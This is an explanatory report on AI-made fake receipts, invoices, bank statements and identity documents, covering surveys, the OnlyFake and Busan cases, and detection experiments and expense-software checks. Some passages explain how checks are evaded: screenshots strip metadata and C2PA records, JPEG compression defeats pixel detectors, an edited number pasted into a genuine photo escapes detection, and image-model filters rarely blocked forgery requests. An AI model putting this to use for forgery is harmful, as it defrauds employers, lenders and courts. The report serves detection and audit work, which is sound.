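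In a Medius survey, 32% of respondents said they would not recognise a fake expense report. Medius presented this as one in three being unable to identify AI-made receipts, although it had asked people to predict their own performance and had not tested them. A separate survey, reported in an opinion article in Accounting Today, found that 67% of chief financial officers thought employees in their organisation were likely to use AI to falsify expenses, but only one in ten respondents said they knew it was already happening.

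All these companies profit when finance departments worry about fake receipts. Medius ended its press release with links to its new receipt detector, and Emburse's chief revenue officer called AI-powered prevention and detection "the only effective defense". Their counts can still be accurate, but commercial interest affects which number goes in the headline, since a share that rises from 0% to 70.8% is much better advertising than $850 of suspicious receipts per company per year.

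### Lost receipts and total losses

Some AI-made receipts are for real purchases, as AppZen acknowledges. An employee who pays $40 for a taxi and loses the receipt may ask a chatbot for a replacement because her company won't reimburse her without one. The receipt is false and she has deceived her employer about its origin, but the company pays only what it would have owed anyway. In Emburse's American results, 40% admitted making a fake receipt, including 6% who did so for a real purchase, or 15% of those who admitted it.

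A detector that examines only the image cannot distinguish a fake that replaces a lost receipt from one for an invented purchase. If 15% of AppZen's 1,471 receipts replaced lost ones, about 220 would be for money employees had really spent. AppZen's dollar total also overstates the loss from inflated receipts. When an employee changes a $60 dinner receipt to $90, the total includes the full $90, but the employer stands to lose $30.

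The $148,143 is the amount employees claimed with the fakes that AppZen's software flagged, not the amount employers lost, because an employer can refuse to pay a flagged claim. Losses come mainly from fakes that nobody caught, and estimating those requires the software's detection rate. If it caught half of the AI-made fakes by value, employees at the 174 companies claimed about $300,000 with them in a year. At a detection rate of 1%, the total would be about $15 million, or $85,000 per company.

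Even $85,000 is well below the $500,000 materiality threshold for the manufacturer with a $10 million profit, and many of AppZen's customers are much larger than that manufacturer. On these numbers, AI-made expense receipts would cost employers money without making a typical large company's accounts misleading. Some companies could still lose far more than the average, which is also a poor guide to losses at small businesses, since they have lower thresholds and often no detection software.

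Larger estimates of the damage have weak support. Thrift repeats a figure of $3.5 billion in "exposure" to travel and expense fraud, $175 million of it from AI-made documents. It does not name the study behind the figure, and exposure is not the same as loss.

A better estimate would come from taking a random sample of paid claims, including those the software had passed, and checking each purchase with the merchant. The sample would need to be large, because if one claim in 1,000 used an AI-made receipt, checking 2,000 claims would turn up about two.

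## False invoices, bank statements and identity documents outside expense claims

Outside expense claims, the evidence comes mainly from criminal cases, banks' reports to the authorities and surveys of finance staff. Investigators have often shown that a document was false without showing that AI made it. They can prove a forgery by asking the bank or government office that supposedly issued the document, and they can usually charge the forger no matter what tool he used.

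### OnlyFake

OnlyFake was an underground website that sold pictures of fake passports and driving licences for $15 each. It became widely known in February 2024 through 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*. 404 Media tested the site and got a picture of a California licence with a made-up name and address, lying on a carpet as if photographed at home. Many companies ask for such a photograph when they check a customer's identity online. 404 Media then used a second fake to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

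The site went offline after the article but was running at a new address by March. Its operator was Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian in his twenties. *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article that draws on an interview with Nazarenko, describes how a United Nations panel then wrote to him that North Korean IT workers had used his documents to get jobs under false names. He refused to hand over the information the panel wanted. According to the article, FBI agents bought fake passports, licences and a Social Security card through the site from May 2024, while Nazarenko was cashing out his earnings through an exchange account in his own name.

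Romania extradited him to the US in September 2025, and he pleaded guilty in February 2026 to conspiracy to commit fraud with identity documents, which carries up to 15 years in prison. In June a judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. The US deported him in August.

It isn't clear how many fakes Nazarenko sold. OnlyFake advertised a capacity of 20,000 documents a day. Prosecutors put the total at 10,000 or more between 2021 and 2024 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*). He agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, which at $15 each would be 80,000 documents, or more with the site's bulk discounts. Either the 10,000 is a very cautious minimum or much of the money came from other sales, such as blank templates.

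### How much of OnlyFake was AI

404 Media wrote in 2024 that it had seen no evidence that OnlyFake used generative AI, although the site claimed to use "neural networks" and is often cited as an early case of AI forgery. *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud*, published by Resistant AI, which sells software for detecting false documents, quotes this caveat and describes how the site layered text, a portrait, a signature and a hologram on a ready-made template. Customers could not download the layered Photoshop file, because they could have stolen the templates from it. Resistant AI thought a model might have produced the portraits and signatures, but it based this on the site's own advertising.

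The business was also older than the AI tools it advertised. *Chasing OnlyFake* (Indra, 2025), another Resistant AI publication, traces it to a group of "passport cloud" websites that looked almost identical in 2021 and sold templates for passports, licences and utility bills. An earlier service by the same seller involved even more manual work. According to Intel 471's *Can deepfakes bypass online ID verifications*, its staff edited a template, printed and laminated the result, and photographed it.

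Nazarenko has since given his own account to Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*. He started by altering passport scans in Photoshop, which could take a week per document. He then made templates to speed up the work, and later a website that filled them in automatically. According to Antipov, he added generative AI only after that, to create faces and backgrounds. The prosecutors' announcement of his guilty plea does not mention AI.

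Some OnlyFake documents were therefore AI-made fakes, since a model had drawn the face or the carpet. Others, in which the customer supplied the photograph, may have been ordinary template fakes. In both kinds, the site used a template for the card's layout and ordinary software to fill in the name and number. The OKX test is good evidence that a cheap picture of a card could pass an online identity check in early 2024, but weak evidence about what image models could do then.

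Closing one such site has not ended the trade. The FBI investigated VerifTools, a similar service, for three years and seized more than $6.4 million, but Indra (2025) calls template sites "unkillable" in *How the FBI took down a template farm (except it didn’t)*.

### What banks reported to the US Treasury

American banks must report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. In an alert of 13 November 2024, FinCEN (2024) wrote that since 2023 a growing number of these reports had described suspected "deepfake media", meaning realistic false pictures, video, audio or text made with AI. Many of the reports involved altered or invented identity documents. Criminals combined these documents with stolen or made-up personal details to open accounts, which they used to receive and launder money from other frauds.

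Those other frauds include tricking people into sending a payment to the wrong account, for example with a false supplier invoice. The sender of the invoice needs an account that investigators cannot easily trace to him. A fake driving licence can help him open one, even though the company that pays the invoice never sees the licence.

Banks often found the fakes when they rechecked the documents a customer had used to open an account. In other cases, they investigated because the customer's use of the account looked suspicious. Many of the fakes in the alert had therefore already passed the bank's first check, and the reports omit any that passed and were never reviewed again.

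Some of FinCEN's warning signs concern the documents. The customer may look much older or younger than the stated date of birth suggests, or two identity documents may contradict each other. A reverse image search may find the portrait in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. That last sign fits what is known of OnlyFake, which used templates for its documents and could add a face generated by a model.

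Most of the other signs concern the customer's behaviour, so they would be just as useful against a perfect forgery. A customer may report repeated technical glitches during a live video check, or use a webcam plug-in that can play a recorded video in place of a live one. A new account may make rapid payments to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges, or the customer may withdraw money as soon as it arrives. FinCEN warns that none of these signs proves fraud. It recommends live video or audio checks and logins that require more than a password.

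FinCEN asked banks to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in relevant reports so that it could find them. The alert doesn't give the number of cases, and it mostly describes AI use that banks suspected. It came out four months before GPT-4o's image generator and covers identity documents far more than bank statements or invoices.

### Payslips and bank statements given to lenders

A lender can compare an applicant's payslip with their bank statement. If the payslip shows a monthly salary of $6,000 after tax, the statement should show deposits of $6,000 from the same employer. This catches an applicant who has altered only one of the documents, but not one who has altered both to match. A coding agent can do the arithmetic for matching alterations in seconds.

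In August 2026 Richard Atkinson, head of fraud and identity for Experian in Australia and New Zealand, said that finding AI-made fake documents by manual review was now "nearing on impossible". Experian is a credit-reporting company that also sells fraud checks. In *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect* (Tchetchenian, 2026), Atkinson said that the quality of false documents rose sharply when Google released Nano Banana Pro in November 2025. He considered mortgages and car loans the most exposed.

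The timing is plausible, since that model drew cleaner text than its predecessors. But Atkinson gave no figures for the correlation, and lenders may also have found more fakes after November because they bought better detection software or started checking documents more closely. If staff can no longer recognise the fakes by eye, Experian's view of the trend must depend on the other checks it and its customers use.

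The day before Atkinson's warning appeared, the Australian financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC announced that a partnership it led had found suspected mortgage fraud that could amount to hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on Sydney properties. The partnership had analysed data from ten large banks in a project called Operation Claw. AUSTRAC referred mortgage brokers, accountants and lawyers to other authorities. Tchetchenian does not report that AI-made documents played any part in the suspect loans. A broker willing to submit false payslips could also get them from a template site or make them in a photo editor.

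### A bank balance shown to a Korean court

The clearest reported case of an AI-made bank document deceiving an official comes from Busan, South Korea. Prosecutors accuse a 27-year-old man of taking about 320 million won ($220,000) from investors between August and October 2025. He allegedly posed as a doctor and said he was launching a cryptocurrency and a cruise ship business. According to Jung's *Man accused of fraud arrested*, he showed the investors a medical licence and records of cryptocurrency holdings that he had made with AI.

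When the police sought a warrant to detain him, he promised to repay the money and gave the judge a certificate of his bank balance. It showed about 904 million won, nearly three times what he was accused of taking. The judge concluded that he could compensate his victims and refused the warrant.

A month later he had repaid nobody, and prosecutors looked at the case again. They already knew he had forged other evidence, so they began to doubt the certificate too. Korean banks issue these certificates online and keep records of them. According to Asia Business Daily's *Posed as a doctor to defraud investors of 320 million won*, prosecutors checked those records and found the certificate was false. They then used a warrant to trace the account, which held 23 won, or less than two US cents. They obtained a new detention warrant and indicted him in February 2026.

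The prosecutors have strong evidence from the bank that the certificate was false. Their evidence that AI made it is less clear. They say that it did, and DL News' *Bogus crypto hotshot duped court with AI-generated transaction records* reports that he used ChatGPT to fake his cryptocurrency records, but these are accusations, not court findings. A balance certificate contains only a name, an account number, a date and one sum, so a photo editor would have been enough to change it.

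One official said that the fakes were almost impossible to recognise with the naked eye. But the judge's mistake was mainly to rely on a certificate supplied by the suspect, who had an obvious reason to exaggerate his balance. The bank's records would have exposed the fake however convincing it looked.

A Korean court has convicted a defendant of forging a non-financial document with AI. The defendant, on trial for using methamphetamine, submitted a petition written with ChatGPT in the name of a sports official. The Seoul Central District Court imposed six months in prison for forgery and other charges, according to Asia Business Daily's *Change the coffee price to 6,300 won*. Korean prosecutors have since started developing their own software to detect AI-made evidence, Lee (2026) reports in *How AI reshapes criminal investigations for South Korean prosecutors*.

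### What surveys of invoice fraud measure

A company that receives a false invoice can rarely tell how the sender made it. A criminal who copies a supplier's genuine invoice could change the bank details with a PDF editor, an image model or a coding agent, and the result might look the same whichever tool they used. The criminal may instead have used AI to write the accompanying email or imitate the supplier's voice on the phone.

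It is hard to learn about AI-made invoices by asking finance staff. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey, conducted for the invoice-software company Yooz, of 750 Americans who work in finance, accounting or accounts payable. Seventy percent said their organisation had experienced an attempted payment fraud in the past two years or could not rule one out. That figure combines organisations that knew of an attempt with those that did not know whether there had been one. The survey also covers every kind of payment fraud, including impersonation by email or telephone that involves no false document.

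The Yooz survey's questions about AI cover what people fear. In it, 48% ranked AI-driven threats such as deepfakes among their biggest emerging worries, and 21% thought finance teams were extremely prepared for them. More concretely, 49% had approved, or nearly approved, an unusual payment request without further checks because it seemed to come from someone they trusted, so a forged invoice would not have to be very good to deceive them.

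Among organisations that knew of an attempt, 28% lost money, and 39% of those losses were $50,000 or more, so about one in nine lost at least that much. Teams that processed invoices mostly by hand lost money in 42% of known attempts, compared with 30% for highly automated teams and 22% for teams that mixed the two. Yooz sells automation, and its results favour using some, though the mixed teams did better than the highly automated ones.

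Yooz also found that 63% of teams using AI had detected fraud attempts, compared with 30% of other teams. The software may have helped, but large companies may also be more likely both to buy AI tools and to attract fraudsters. If so, they would detect more attempts even with the same checks.

*Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, which PYMNTS produced with the payments company Bottomline, draws on a smaller November 2026 survey of 150 American finance executives. In it, 68% said AI gives fraudsters the upper hand. Among teams with at least partly automated verification, 65% said they stopped nine in ten fraud attempts before losing money, but companies cannot know what share they stopped, because they cannot count the false invoices they paid without noticing.

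A useful survey would cover specific false invoices and whether anyone had worked out how the sender made them. Most respondents would probably say that nobody had tried.

### Deceived auditors

None of these cases involves an external auditor. The closest is the Busan case, in which the judge accepted a bank document from the person it was meant to check, as an auditor does when accepting a company's bank statements from its managers. If AI-made documents have deceived auditors since 2025, the public might not know yet, for several reasons.

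Accounting frauds in the ACFE's 2026 survey ran for a median of 24 months before anyone found them. A scheme that began on the day OpenAI released its image model in March 2025 would have been running for about 20 months by December 2026. If such schemes last as long as those in the survey, more than half would still be undiscovered, and those that started later would have had even less time to be found. The true median is probably longer, since the survey leaves out frauds that nobody ever found.

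Even when a company finds false invoices in its accounts, it may dismiss the managers responsible and correct the figures without describing the documents in public. Audit firms keep their clients' papers confidential and have little reason to disclose that they accepted a forgery. The details tend to emerge when a regulator disciplines the auditor or investors sue, often years after the audit.

Even then, the record may not show whether AI was involved. A regulator examining a failed audit would ask whether the auditor should have doubted a bank statement or contacted the bank, and it could answer both questions without finding out which program the managers used to forge the statement.

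## Whether people and software can recognise the fakes

In November 2025 Ian Pay, head of data analytics and tech at the accountants' institute ICAEW, said he had yet to see an AI-made receipt that would fool him. He told reviewers to look for missing VAT or store numbers, and for wear that is too even, because real receipts have odd smudges and folds. Experiments partly support him. People and the better AI models caught most receipts that a 2025 image model had drawn from scratch, but did far worse when a model had changed one number in a picture of a real receipt.

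Four of the five main experiments have authors at Scam.ai, which sells detection software and benefits if companies stop trusting free detectors and their own ability to spot fakes by eye. The fifth comes from the Chinese search company Baidu and several universities. Researchers at universities in Montreal and Sichuan ran two other tests that help check Scam.ai's results.

### Receipts generated from scratch

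Zhang and colleagues mixed their 935 generated receipts with 300 genuine ones from public collections. Thirty people recruited online each rated about 100 of these for realism on a scale from 1 to 5, typically spending 14 seconds on each. The researchers did not ask them directly whether a receipt was fake, but counted a score of 3 or less as a verdict of "fake". By this measure, the group had a detection rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 12%.

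Those rates depend heavily on the cut-off. If only scores of 1 and 2 count as "fake", the rates fall to 48.5% and 6%. If scores of 1 to 4 count, they rise to 93% and 31%. On average, people gave the fakes 2.6 and the genuine receipts 4.5, a wider gap than any of the five AI models in the study produced. Typography was the strongest clue. Annotators called it realistic on 24% of the fakes and 83% of the genuine receipts.

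The researchers asked the AI models directly whether each receipt was fake. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 97.2% of the fake receipts and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the genuine ones. (The identifier in the paper, claude-sonnet-4-6, belongs to a later version.) Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 80.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the genuine receipts. Grok 4 missed only one fake but also flagged 90% of the genuine receipts, which makes it useless for this task. Llama 4 Scout caught only 11% of the fakes.

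Zhang and colleagues attribute the best models' lead over people to arithmetic. For nearly every fake, Claude reported that the items did not add up, and 14 seconds is too short for a person to add ten prices. But the annotators were told to judge only appearance, so the experiment doesn't show how a reviewer with a calculator would do.

The file formats may also have helped the models, because every fake was a PNG and every genuine receipt was a JPEG. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint traces, which a model could have used to separate some of the receipts. The false alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates because they are based on 300 receipts. Claude wrongly flagged 21 of them, or 7.0%, and the researchers put the plausible range at 4.4% to 10%.

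### When the sums add up

Newer image tools can calculate a receipt's total before they draw it, so Zhang and colleagues estimated how well the models would detect fakes without checking the arithmetic. They counted a flag only if the model had also given the receipt a low score for appearance or found a factual problem, such as an implausible address. They compared F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Claude's score fell from 0.975 to 0.918 and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840. GPT-5 Nano, which had relied more on arithmetic, fell from 0.685 to 0.518.

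The F1 scores overstate the ability of the best models, which the researchers call surprisingly resilient, because three-quarters of the collection was fake. Anyone who called every receipt fake would score 0.862, which is higher than Gemini's estimated score without arithmetic. The estimate also weakens the paper's explanation for why Claude did better than people. Claude would still score 0.918 without arithmetic, compared with the annotators' 0.852, so arithmetic accounts for only about half of its lead.

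The estimate may still be too generous, because it removes only the wrong sums, and newer tools can get the address right too.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *TextRich*, using fakes from a newer model. They mixed 1,095 receipts generated by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 with 986 genuine ones and asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, to label each picture real or AI-generated. It correctly identified 927 of the fakes (85%) and wrongly flagged 36 genuine receipts (3.7%). A general-purpose model could therefore still recognise most wholly generated receipts in 2026, even those from a much better image model.

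The Sichuan researchers told GPT-Image-2 to avoid real personal information and not to reproduce existing documents. A forger would instead copy a real shop's receipt as closely as possible, so the 85% may be too high for real fraud. Qwen caught only 69 of 1,000 generated tables, which suggests it may also miss fake bank statements, since they consist mostly of tables.

### One altered number in a genuine receipt

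In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu and colleagues tested three detectors on 812 genuine documents and 812 in which an image model had changed one number. TruFor, a general forgery detector, looks for places where the faint noise pattern left by a camera changes. DocTamper looks for breaks in typography and fine image texture, and its developers trained it on documents that software had altered by conventional editing. The third was GPT-4o, which the researchers asked whether any number had been altered.

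On images edited with an inpainting model, TruFor had an AUC of 0.751, DocTamper 0.563 and GPT-4o 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. TruFor and DocTamper score 0.96 and 0.98 on the kinds of edits they were built to detect. Conventional editing copies or pastes pixels, which leaves seams and duplicated patches. An inpainting model generates new pixels to match the surrounding noise and texture, so it leaves far fewer traces for either detector to find.

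TruFor's map of suspicious pixels often marked the edited area, but its overall score for the document was too low to separate fakes reliably from genuine documents. Wu and colleagues think recalibrating that score might recover much of the lost performance. TruFor did much better on Gemini's edits (0.778) than on Ideogram's (0.521), though the Ideogram result comes from only 85 altered documents.

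Many of the altered numbers were telephone or street numbers, which neither GPT-4o nor a person could check against the rest of the receipt. In that respect, the test is harder than detecting a typical expense fraud, which changes an amount.

In April 2026 many of the same researchers published a follow-up, *When the Forger Is the Judge*, with more than 3,000 documents altered by GPT-Image-2. People who saw an altered document beside its original picked out the fake 50.1% of the time, about what guessing would give. A finance reviewer's task should be harder, since a reviewer has no original for comparison.

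| Detector | AUC on edits by Gemini and Ideogram | AUC on edits by GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.751 | 0.599 |
| DocTamper | 0.563 | 0.585 |
| OpenAI model asked for a verdict | 0.509 (GPT-4o) | 0.532 (GPT-Image-2) |

TruFor lost most of its remaining advantage over chance, probably because the newer model disturbs the camera noise less. GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of its own fakes as genuine, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, and more detailed instructions made it worse at spotting them by prompting false reasoning. OpenAI's filters blocked only about 10% of the suspicious requests in the researchers' tests.

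### Why one altered number is harder to find

A model that generates a whole receipt can make a mistake anywhere on it, and a reviewer needs to notice only one. When a model alters a single number, the rest of the receipt is genuine. The altered region in *AIForge-Doc* typically covered less than 1% of the image, so a detector that combines evidence from the whole image mostly measures unaltered pixels.

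This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't compare the two kinds of fake directly, because Claude never judged the *AIForge-Doc* edits and GPT-4o never judged the generated receipts. *Beyond Natural Images*, the Baidu study by Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), offers the closest comparison. It tested the same detectors on whole documents and on edited photographs of documents. Half of the pictures in each test were fake, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

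In their tests, the best existing detector was right 99.5% of the time on whole documents and 99.2% of the time on edited ones made with Seedream 4.5, an image model from ByteDance. The likely reason is that many editing models redraw the entire picture, even when asked to change one word, which leaves traces of the model everywhere. Wu and colleagues instead cut out the altered number and pasted it back into the original photograph, which a forger could do in a free photo editor. Every other pixel stayed as the camera recorded it.

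Some whole-picture edits were also hard to find. None of the nine existing detectors exceeded 55% accuracy on documents edited with Google's Nano Banana 2.

### Detectors made for photographs

Most detectors of AI images were trained on photographs of people, objects and landscapes. To measure how much worse they perform on documents, Fu and colleagues took 545 photographs of documents and 545 ordinary photographs, and used the same image models at the same settings to redraw both sets. They then adjusted six detectors so that each wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine pictures. The best detector caught 73% of the redrawn ordinary photographs and 59% of the redrawn documents. Across all six, the average AUC was about 0.07 lower on documents.

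The researchers attributed part of the loss of accuracy to blank areas in the documents. Most detectors found the best evidence that a model had drawn the image at the edges of letters, and little in the empty background. Many detectors examine only a square from the middle of a picture, which on a document may contain almost no text. When Fu and colleagues moved the square to the area with the most text, the average accuracy of their own detector rose from 69.5% to 79.1%. Training the detector on about 46,000 document images raised its accuracy to 85.3%, compared with 70.2% for the best existing detector.

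Retraining the detector helped more with some fakes than others. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 83.9% on whole documents generated by GPT-Image-2, but changed little on photographed documents edited with Nano Banana 2, ending at 60.6%. On images of electronic documents edited with Nano Banana 2, the retrained detector's accuracy was exactly 50%. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (2026) attributes such failures to narrow training collections, which may cover one kind of image, one language or very few image models. Detectors trained on broader collections can do better, at least on some fakes. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reached 95.8% accuracy on a benchmark of GPT-Image-2 pictures.

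The best cut-off for a detector also depends on how much text a document contains. To keep false alarms at 5%, one detector in the Baidu study needed a cut-off of 0.78 for blank areas but 0.21 for areas dense with text. A company that used 0.5 for everything would probably raise too many false alarms on taxi slips, which have little text, and miss too many fake supermarket receipts, which have a lot.

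Ordinary image compression can make detection software much less effective. The best specialised detector in *TextRich*, NPR, uses the relationships between neighbouring pixels and caught 81% of the generated images. After Wang and colleagues saved the same images as JPEGs at a moderate quality setting, it caught almost none. Online platforms often compress pictures when people upload them, so uploading a fake might be enough to defeat such a detector.

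Compression also weakens detection that relies on watermarks. *VeriOrigin* (2026) describes a hidden watermark that the issuer adds to a genuine page so that software can later find any altered region. On 100 altered pages from *AIForge-Doc*, the method located the changes with an F1 score of 0.955, which dropped to 0.319 after mild JPEG compression.

### Altered bank statements and payslips

A native PDF edited by a coding agent gives little evidence of forgery to human reviewers or to detectors that examine camera noise or pixels drawn by a model.

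Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, started with 47 genuine PDFs, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms, that banks, brokers and employers had issued to one of the researchers. AI coding agents replaced the owner's name, address and account numbers with those of three invented loan applicants, producing 134 forged files. The agents left every amount, date and balance unchanged.

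The researchers hired three freelancers with experience as underwriters or loan processors and gave each of them one applicant's file. The freelancers knew they were taking part in research, but nobody told them the documents were forged. They marked 115 of 132 documents as clear, 15 as suspicious and two as lacking enough information.

Only 14 of the judgements (10.6%) named a real sign of the forgery, and in all 14 it was a mismatched identifier. Nine reviewer notes pointed out different account numbers within one document, three pointed to taxpayer numbers that differed between forms, and two said that a letter about an account could not be linked to the applicant's brokerage statement. The agents had created these mismatches by mistake, and the researchers knowingly left them in.

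No one identified the forgery from its appearance. Reviewers complained about cropped-looking transactions and uneven backgrounds on seven savings statements, but the genuine statements looked the same. They also questioned a large transfer and an account with a zero balance, but both were real. No one mentioned that the bookmarks in some payslips still contained the original owner's name, though the reviewers' PDF software may not have displayed bookmarks.

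The 10.6% is a poor estimate of how underwriters in general would do. Only three reviewers took part, each with a different file, and the same mistake often appeared in several documents. The job paid $25 or $30 and was advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows at most about four minutes per document. A bank's own staff might take more care or contact the employer. One reviewer also changed 18 verdicts from suspicious to clear after reporting that the labels were wrong.

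The experiment included no genuine files, so it couldn't measure how often real documents are mistaken for fakes. It also didn't test changes to amounts, the edits most useful to someone inflating their income. The notes are better evidence about how people detect fakes. Although the forger had made mistakes, three experienced people spotted the fakes only when they compared one number with another.

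### Appearance, arithmetic and comparison between documents

Visual checks worked best on receipts generated entirely by AI in 2025, when crooked lettering and overly even wear were common. They failed on edited PDFs and documents with a single altered number because nearly everything on the page was genuine. Better image models will make these checks even less effective.

Ordinary software can read the figures from a receipt and check that they add up, without a large AI model or any judgement about how the document looks. This check should catch many receipts from early image models, and any edit that raises a total without changing the items. But it can't detect a changed date, name or account number, and a coding agent can make all the figures agree. Genuine receipts can also fail if the software misreads a crumpled line or mishandles a discount. Zhang and colleagues' table of arithmetic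 errors covers only the fakes, so it doesn't show how often genuine receipts fail.

Comparison between documents was the only check that found any of the edited PDFs. Reviewers reported 9 of the 23 cases in which a document contradicted itself, but only 5 of the 78 in which it contradicted another document. They found nothing in the 31 cases without a contradiction.

Software should be much better than people at spotting mismatched identifiers. Ren and colleagues' checks found them in 101 of the 132 reviewed documents, over seven times as many as the reviewers reported. However, Ren and colleagues could consult the genuine originals to see which mismatches came from the forgery. A lender has no originals, and honest applicants may have moved house or hold several accounts, so the same check would raise false alarms.

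A careful forger can also remove this clue by using the same false account number on every document, though Ren and colleagues did not test a fully consistent set of documents.

### False alarms when fakes are rare

People looking for fake receipts also reject many genuine ones. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 adults pictures like those submitted in consumer and insurance disputes, including damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Each person saw 20 pictures, half of them AI-generated, and knew that some might be fake. They recognised 71% of the fake receipts but also called 51% of the genuine ones fake, the highest false alarm rate of any category. The test had only 20 genuine receipts, and participants could not zoom in.

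Pay couldn't know about any fake receipt that had fooled him, because he would have taken it for genuine. His confidence was reasonable for wholly generated receipts in November 2025, since Zhang and colleagues' annotators flagged most of them at a glance. A week after ICAEW published his comments, Google released Nano Banana Pro. In the Montreal test, people recognised only 48.5% of that model's pictures as AI-made across all categories. Even when they said they were completely certain of an answer, they were wrong 18% of the time.

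Paid expense reviewers have more experience than these volunteers, but nobody has published a test of them on a mix of real and fake receipts. Experience would have to make an enormous difference to help with single-number edits, which people could not pick out even with the original beside them.

Tan and colleagues also tested four AI models, which made the opposite mistake. They never called a genuine picture fake, but GPT-5.1 caught only 32% of the fakes. On receipts, Gemini 3 Flash was right 90% of the time, which means it caught about 88% of the fakes with no false alarms. That is a strong result, but the test included only 20 genuine receipts, too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A model that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine receipts would still have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none of the 20.

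A small difference in the false alarm rate matters a great deal when fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 receipts are fake, at Claude's rates it would flag 97 of the fakes and 693 genuine receipts. Only about 12% of the 790 flagged receipts would be fake.

| Who or what judged the receipts | Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are correct if 1% of receipts are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
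| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 80.7% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Wang and colleagues | 84.7% | 3.7% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Zhang and colleagues | 97.2% | 7.0% | 12% |
| Annotators rating realism | Zhang and colleagues | 77.0% | 12.0% | 6% |
| People asked for a verdict | Tan and colleagues | 70.9% | 51.3% | 1% |
| Grok 4 | Zhang and colleagues | 99.9% | 90.3% | 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash misses more fakes than Claude, but its flags are twice as likely to be correct. These figures are for wholly generated receipts. The share of correct flags would be much lower for documents with a single number edited, because detectors can barely tell those fakes from genuine documents.

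Staff also have to spend time checking each flag. At ten minutes each, Claude's 790 flags would take about 130 hours. At AppZen's average of $101 per AI-made receipt, the 97 fakes would be worth about $9,800, or roughly $75 per hour of checking. If only one receipt in 1,000 were fake, staff would spend almost as long to find about ten fakes, stopping about $8 of false claims per hour.

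## What expense-software companies now check

Reviewing suspicious pictures by hand can cost more than the fakes are worth, so expense-software companies look for evidence that a program can check. Suppose a salesman asks ChatGPT for a receipt for a $95 dinner in Chicago that never took place. He uploads it to his employer's expense app and asks to be reimbursed, as if he had paid with his own card. How the receipt is handled depends on which software the employer uses and how the employer has set it up. Most descriptions of these checks come from the companies that sell them.

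### The file's metadata

An image file usually contains metadata, such as the time a photograph was taken and the camera or program that produced it. When GPT-4o's image generator came out, Ramp built a check in 24 hours that read only this metadata. In Accounting Today's *Ramp releases tool to detect AI-generated receipts*, Ramp's Dave Wieseneck compared the check to a locked front door, which deters a casual thief but not a professional one. The company was also considering pixel analysis, but wanted to avoid flagging genuine receipts. Ramp's help page *Automatically flag transactions with policy flags* still describes the "likely AI-generated" flag as a metadata check.

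The salesman can get past the metadata check by taking a screenshot or photographing his screen, because either creates a new file without the original metadata. SAP Concur, another large expense-software company, acknowledges this limit in The Decoder's *AI fuels a new wave of fake receipts, according to SAP Concur*.

Ramp's flag on a fake receipt may not stop the payment. An employer can treat the flag as a warning, in which case the software can still approve the expense automatically, or as a breach of policy, which sends the expense to the employee's manager. Ramp also clears a flag when the employee uploads a new receipt that meets the rules, so a screenshot of the same fake might be enough to clear it.

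### Provenance marks

A provenance mark is metadata or a hidden watermark that records where a file came from, such as an AI model. OpenAI now puts both in the images its models generate.

The metadata follows a standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. OpenAI attaches a cryptographically signed record to the file. Software checks the signature to see who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it since. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, the result includes the issuer, the model and the time the model generated the image. For the salesman, that time might be two weeks after the supposed dinner. But the record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it. Converting the file to another format can also remove it.

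The watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which changes an image's pixels in ways people cannot see. A matching detector looks for the resulting pattern. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) reported in *SynthID-Image* that Google had already marked more than ten billion images and video frames. OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

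The pattern is in the pixels, so a screenshot normally copies it. Gowal and colleagues found that a version of SynthID offered to partner companies withstood common image changes at least as well as competing watermarks. But OpenAI warns that heavy cropping or compression can make the mark undetectable, and that a screenshot can weaken it. Its guidance does not cover phone photographs of a screen or printout, the most natural way for a forger to make a receipt look like paper. EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that internet users have built tools that they claim remove SynthID.

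A forger can avoid both marks by using a model whose developer adds neither, including one that runs on his own computer. OpenAI's checking tool finds only OpenAI's marks, and the company does not promise them for older models it is about to retire, such as GPT-Image-1. If a forger alters one number and pastes it into the original photograph, as Wu and colleagues did, the marked area would probably be too small to find. OpenAI also adds C2PA records to PDFs exported from some of its tools, but a bank statement edited on the forger's computer by a coding agent's program may never go through that export.

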